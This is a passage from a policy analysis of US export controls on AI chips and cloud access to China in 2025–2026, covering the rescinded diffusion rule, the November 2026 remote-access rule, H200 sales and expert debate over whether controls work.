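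Horowitz named ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as one company that legally rented American technology this way. CSIS cited projections that Malaysia's data centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, and that ByteDance would lease 628 megawatts of it.

The diffusion rule would have limited this partly by leaving fewer chips to rent in the middle group. It also required validated companies to check who their customers were and to notify the authorities when someone trained an advanced model. Horowitz thought the Trump administration might keep the cloud provisions even if it rejected the limits on chips and data centres.

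On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the whole rule and told its officials not to enforce it. According to Kharon, a research firm, BIS said that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and had reduced dozens of countries to second-tier status. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a hard line on China, also found the rule too rigid, but in *Trump Administration Discards Proposed Framework for Preventing Diversion of AI Tech* (2025) it expected China to exploit the gaps that would remain.

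The same day, however, BIS warned that American chips or cloud services used to train models for Chinese companies might need a licence. The guidance created no new rule, but it had some legal force. Some export controls apply only if a seller knows how a buyer will use the goods, and Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* explained that the guidance made it harder for sellers to plead ignorance. Officials reportedly disagreed about how much further to go, according to ORF America's *Trump’s Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*.

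### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The administration adopted a much stronger measure eighteen months later. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies that are based in China or another embargoed country, or that are owned by a company based in one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also covers later changes in use. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence at that point, even though the chips have not moved.

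The threshold equals about 760 H100s, less than half of the diffusion rule's small-order allowance. With servers and cooling, an H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 760 of them need about one megawatt, a tiny fraction of what ByteDance was expected to lease in Malaysia. Even at full use, these chips would take more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work across several connected sites.

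Horowitz was therefore right that the administration might treat cloud access differently from the chip limits. He expected that it might do this by keeping Biden's provisions, but it made its own rule instead. The new rule is also broader, applying to data centres regardless of who runs them, whereas Horowitz had described the 2025 provisions as covering services from American companies.

Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule has one large exemption, for the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. This could matter a great deal to ByteDance, since TikTok depends on such a system. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable.

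The rule was also unusual in who wrote it. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, and Stan quoted a CFR fellow as saying they had never seen a BIS rule that the agency did not write itself.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it describes as having a higher risk of diversion. American companies can still supply their own operations there if the exporter files reports. Carnegie had predicted a similar pattern, with controls following suspected smuggling from region to region, including into Latin America. The administration has also gone back to sorting countries by risk, though its list is far shorter than Biden's middle group.

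The rule formally removed most of the diffusion rule, including the licence requirement for model weights. The government can still control models under the 2018 law behind the export controls, which remains in force. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a government letter, sent after the May 2025 announcement, that required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. The letter applied to named models from one company, whereas the diffusion rule would have covered every closed model above a published threshold.

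## The H200 decision and the dispute over whether controls work

On December 8, 2025, President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Both chips have a TPP of about 15,830, more than six times that of the H20, which until then was the best AI chip Nvidia could sell there.

Policy on the H20 had already changed twice that year. As Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) recounts, the Commerce Department blocked the chip in April 2025, leading Nvidia to write off $5.5 billion, then promised licences in July. Trump defended the reversal in August by calling the chip "obsolete". But Chinese authorities, citing security concerns, told companies not to buy it, and Nvidia stopped making it. With the H200, the administration hoped to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips that were a step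 behind the best. It also worried that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor, which would have made the controls less useful.

The program had paused its weekly digest a year earlier, so CFR's fullest responses came from outside the program, in two articles by Chris McGuire, CFR's senior fellow for China and emerging technologies. Neither article carries the program's label, and McGuire is not on its list of experts.

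McGuire also helped make the policy he was defending. The Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *Are We Ready?* introduces him as a former deputy senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council. He spent almost three years there and worked on the chip controls under Biden. He knows what the controls were for, but he also has a stake in their success.

### Counting Huawei's chips

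In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire tested the claim that Huawei was catching up with Nvidia. He multiplied the TPP of each company's chips by the number it would make, taking the performance figures from the roadmaps both companies published in 2025. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, has a TPP of roughly 12,700, about 80 percent of the H200's. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as the 910C, and McGuire expected the gap to reach seventeen times by the second half of 2027. Huawei's two new chips for 2026 have a lower TPP than the 910C. He thought this might mean that SMIC, which allied tool controls had held at 7 nanometres, was struggling to make the more powerful design.

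The number of chips was harder to establish. The Commerce Department put China's 2025 output at 200,000 AI chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire used 400,000 for his median case and 800,000 for an aggressive one.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
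| Huawei chips, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, median case | Under 3% | About 2% | 1% |
| The same share, aggressive case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

The 2025 result is easy to reproduce. In the aggressive case, Huawei's 800,000 chips at 12,700 TPP each come to about 10 billion TPP. Four fifths of Nvidia's 4.5 million chips were Blackwells, and the rest were older Hopper chips like the H200. If the average Blackwell chip had a TPP of 48,000, halfway between the B200 and the GB300, Nvidia's total was about 187 billion. Huawei's total is then a little over 5 percent of Nvidia's.

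Doubling Huawei's output makes little difference to this conclusion. The choice of comparison matters more. McGuire compared Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide sales, which is a good test of whether Huawei could replace Nvidia as a supplier. It is a poorer test of whether a Chinese company could train a leading model, because that takes one large cluster, and 2 percent of Nvidia's output is still a lot of computing power. Even in the median case, Huawei's 2026 chips would equal about 650,000 H200s on paper, while the largest data centre operating when McGuire wrote, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had the equivalent of 275,000 by his figures. Less power would be available for training in practice, because Chinese companies would have to share the chips and also use them to serve customers. DeepSeek's researchers also found that the 910C performed only 60 percent as well as an H100.

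The size of the gap also depends on how performance is measured. TPP uses a chip's best result at any bit length, and the GB300 gets its score of about 60,000 on 4-bit numbers, which are mainly useful for running finished models. On the 16-bit numbers common in training, it scores about 40,000, so its advantage over the 910C falls from about five times to three. McGuire thought that TPP understated Nvidia's lead because it did not count fast arithmetic on short numbers, but the 60,000 score already includes it.

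The least certain assumption is that Huawei's output would grow steadily. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon inside finished chips. Each 910C chip contains two, so these dies were enough for almost 1.5 million chips. Huawei's 2025 output is therefore a poor guide to how much SMIC can make. The research firm SemiAnalysis thought that Huawei could produce 1.5 million dies that year but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked high-bandwidth memory. Output could jump if Chinese companies learned to make that memory in volume, but otherwise even the median case might be too high.

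Events in 2026 have supported the Nvidia half of the estimate. Nvidia has shipped its new Vera Rubin systems and reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 25, up 110 percent in a year. That revenue is consistent with McGuire's assumption of 50 percent more chips but does not confirm it, because newer chips cost more. Huawei does not publish a count of its AI chips, so the 4 percent figure for 2026 is still an estimate.

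### The rule of January 2026

BIS put Trump's decision into a regulation on January 13, 2026. It agreed to consider licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth within a limit of 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. For each product, the number of chips sent to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. BIS still presumes it will refuse licences for Chinese-owned data centres abroad. The chips also had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China so Washington could charge a 25 percent import tariff.

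McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, called the rule incoherent because it treated these exports as a serious danger and then created a way to approve them. He thought the volume cap was too generous to offer much protection. Analysts estimated that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s in the United States, so the cap would allow about one million for China, and possibly another million H100s. He calculated that a million H200s would raise the AI computing power installed in China in 2026 by 250 percent, compared with relying on Chinese chips alone.

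McGuire's December figures imply a smaller increase. His median case for 2026 is 500,000 Ascend 910Cs and 500,000 of the new Ascend 950s, which have a TPP of about 8,000 each, for a combined 10.3 billion TPP. A million H200s would add 15.8 billion, an increase of about 150 percent. The new total would be about 2.5 times the old one, so he may have given the total as the increase. In his aggressive case the increase is under 80 percent, which is still large.

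McGuire's other objection concerned the promises that exporters must make. A seller must certify that its Chinese orders will not delay any American order or divert manufacturing capacity from American customers. He doubted that any seller could honestly certify this, because high-bandwidth memory was scarce and its makers could not quickly produce more. A seller must also certify that its customers have "robust" checks to keep the chips from the Chinese military. The likely buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which have documented ties to the military and security services, and the Pentagon lists Tencent as a Chinese military company.

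He expected the Commerce Department to struggle to enforce either certification because it would have to prove that the seller knew it was false. Officials can't easily trace how one order affected a worldwide memory shortage, or see who uses a server inside a Chinese company. This is a good argument against relying on penalties after a sale, but a weaker one against the licensing system itself, since BIS can refuse an application without proving anything about the seller. But Washington later approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, even though Tencent was on the Pentagon's list.

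McGuire also worried about what would come next. He estimated that if the government applied the same 50 percent formula to the GB300 a year later, China could buy 2.5 million of them. He concluded that the United States should stop selling AI chips to China altogether.

### How many H200s arrived

In December, McGuire assumed that Nvidia would export three million H200s to China in 2026. China could not otherwise make that much computing power in a year until 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies reportedly ordered two million, but by mid-May, according to Brookings, they had received none because Beijing would not let them buy the chips. After meeting Xi Jinping that month, Trump said the Chinese "want to try and develop their own".

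Washington licensed more buyers over the summer, but Li (2026) still described July deliveries as negligible in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. Beijing relented slightly in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence was understood to allow up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries. The rest were to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. At the end of the month, Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China, as Stan (2026) noted in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*.

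AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) put Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper products to China at $2.4 billion for the quarter to October 25. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Nvidia was reportedly asking about $27,000 a chip when Chinese companies placed their first orders. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 90,000 chips, so probably tens of thousands reached the mainland. Even 90,000 would be only 3 percent of the exports McGuire had assumed, and would add about 14 percent to Huawei's output in his median case.

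A much larger number may have reached Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cited two people who said about 600,000 H200s were in storage there. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because at $27,000 each the chips would be worth about $16 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales to China, or the count was too high.

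On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not say why. Beijing's limits are one possible reason, and politics in Washington is another. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* described heightened scrutiny of the China business after allegations about the private life of her predecessor, Jensen Huang, who had resigned the week before.

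### Substitution and the lost market

Beijing's refusal fits poorly with McGuire's account of Chinese motives. In December he had called its earlier ban on the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get a better chip. But when Washington offered the better chip, Beijing let in only a small number. He had also mentioned a less likely explanation, that the Chinese government did not understand how few chips China could make.

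Brookings offered a more convincing explanation, that Beijing understood the drawbacks and accepted them in order to build a domestic industry. China similarly kept Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic payment card market for years, although their networks were better, while China UnionPay caught up. Mastercard processed its first domestic transaction in China only in 2024. Beijing also had reason to doubt that it could rely on American chips, because Washington had banned the H20 in April and allowed it in July. If Chinese companies built their systems around the H200, Washington could cut them off again.

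Chinese companies were already replacing foreign chips with domestic ones. In 2023, Huawei put a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC in a phone. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips, and the model came close to the best American ones. Huawei now says that stacking layers of circuits will let it match TSMC's 1.4-nanometre process by 2031 without the EUV machines it cannot buy. In 2021, Segal had described the start of this shift.

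McGuire accepts that China catches up quickly in many industries. In *Are We Ready?* he cited electric vehicles and drones, and said that China had 90 percent of the world drone market. He considers chips an exception because they depend on machines that only a few companies can make. The payment card comparison is weak on this point because UnionPay did not need an equivalent of ASML. Huawei has not yet fulfilled its promise for 2031.

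The substitution argument also gives little reason to sell H200s now. If Beijing is determined to keep American chips out, lifting the controls will not bring back the old market. Brookings accepted this and said American companies had permanently lost their place in China. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China. The $2.4 billion it earned there in the autumn quarter of 2026 was about 2 percent of its data-centre revenue.

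The loss has not visibly hurt Nvidia, because demand elsewhere has grown quickly. Brookings was more concerned about the rest of the world, where American companies still lead. It feared that Washington would extend controls to third countries and drive their buyers towards Chinese suppliers. McGuire instead expected H200 sales to China to help Chinese suppliers compete abroad. Huawei's chips are scarce, so China has few to export, but a large supply of H200s in China would free some for data centres abroad.

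### Whether efficient models make chips less important

In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, McGuire argues at length with Sebastian Mallaby, CFR's senior fellow for international economics. Mallaby supported the controls in 2022 but began to doubt them in early 2025, when DeepSeek released a very good model despite more than two years of restrictions.

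He estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones, and thought such a short delay mattered less than how quickly companies put AI to use. A law firm, for example, has to get its clients' consent and secure their data before it can use a better model. Brookings made a similar case. For many business tasks, a model that is a few months old is good enough. China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, by some estimates its models cost about a sixth as much to use, and its government is pushing companies to adopt them.

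Chinese developers can also learn from the leaders through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to many questions. This saves them much of the cost of producing expert training data. McGuire agreed that distillation helped China follow quickly, but said it could replace only some of the work of training and none of the computing needed to serve users.

His main reply was that the controls would hurt more over time. The computing power needed to train a leading model had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, or almost eighteenfold every two years. In his aggressive case, Huawei's total output would grow only about threefold between 2025 and 2027. He thought that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough computing power to train a leading model in a reasonable time, unless the United States sold it chips. DeepSeek and Alibaba both say a shortage of computing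 power holds them back.

This forecast depends on training requirements growing at that rate. If better algorithms provide more of the progress, the shortage will matter less. McGuire conceded that algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, and that a small open model might one day do dangerous things on a home computer. Chip controls may therefore help the United States stay ahead, but they are much less likely to keep a particular ability out of China permanently.

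Mallaby also pressed McGuire on enforcement. He acknowledged that smuggling was a problem and that DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on American cloud services. The remote-access rule of November 2026 has since addressed much of the cloud problem.

Mallaby's most original objection was that the controls hurt diplomacy. He argued that by treating China as the main threat, Washington had given up a chance to work with it on keeping powerful AI away from terrorists and rogue states. He wanted a bargain like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which both countries would restrict powerful open models and supply safer AI to everyone else. On a recent trip, he had found Chinese academics and company leaders seriously debating how to keep models in line with human intentions.

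McGuire said that the Biden administration had considered cooperation but rejected it because officials believed that Beijing saw arms control as a trick the United States had used to win the Cold War, and would not negotiate in good faith. He added that rivals can cooperate on safety without sharing technology, as Washington and Moscow quietly did on locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Neither McGuire nor Mallaby could show how China would have responded to an offer to cooperate. Mallaby's evidence came from researchers and executives, who do not set Chinese policy, and McGuire's came from officials who never put the offer to Beijing.

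### Congress

Some members of Congress wanted tighter limits than the administration did. The January rule borrowed from one of their proposals, the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Congress left that bill out of the annual defence act it passed in December 2025. As of December 3, 2026, Congress was again considering stricter chip controls as part of the defence bill, and the Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were seeking Trump's approval before moving ahead.
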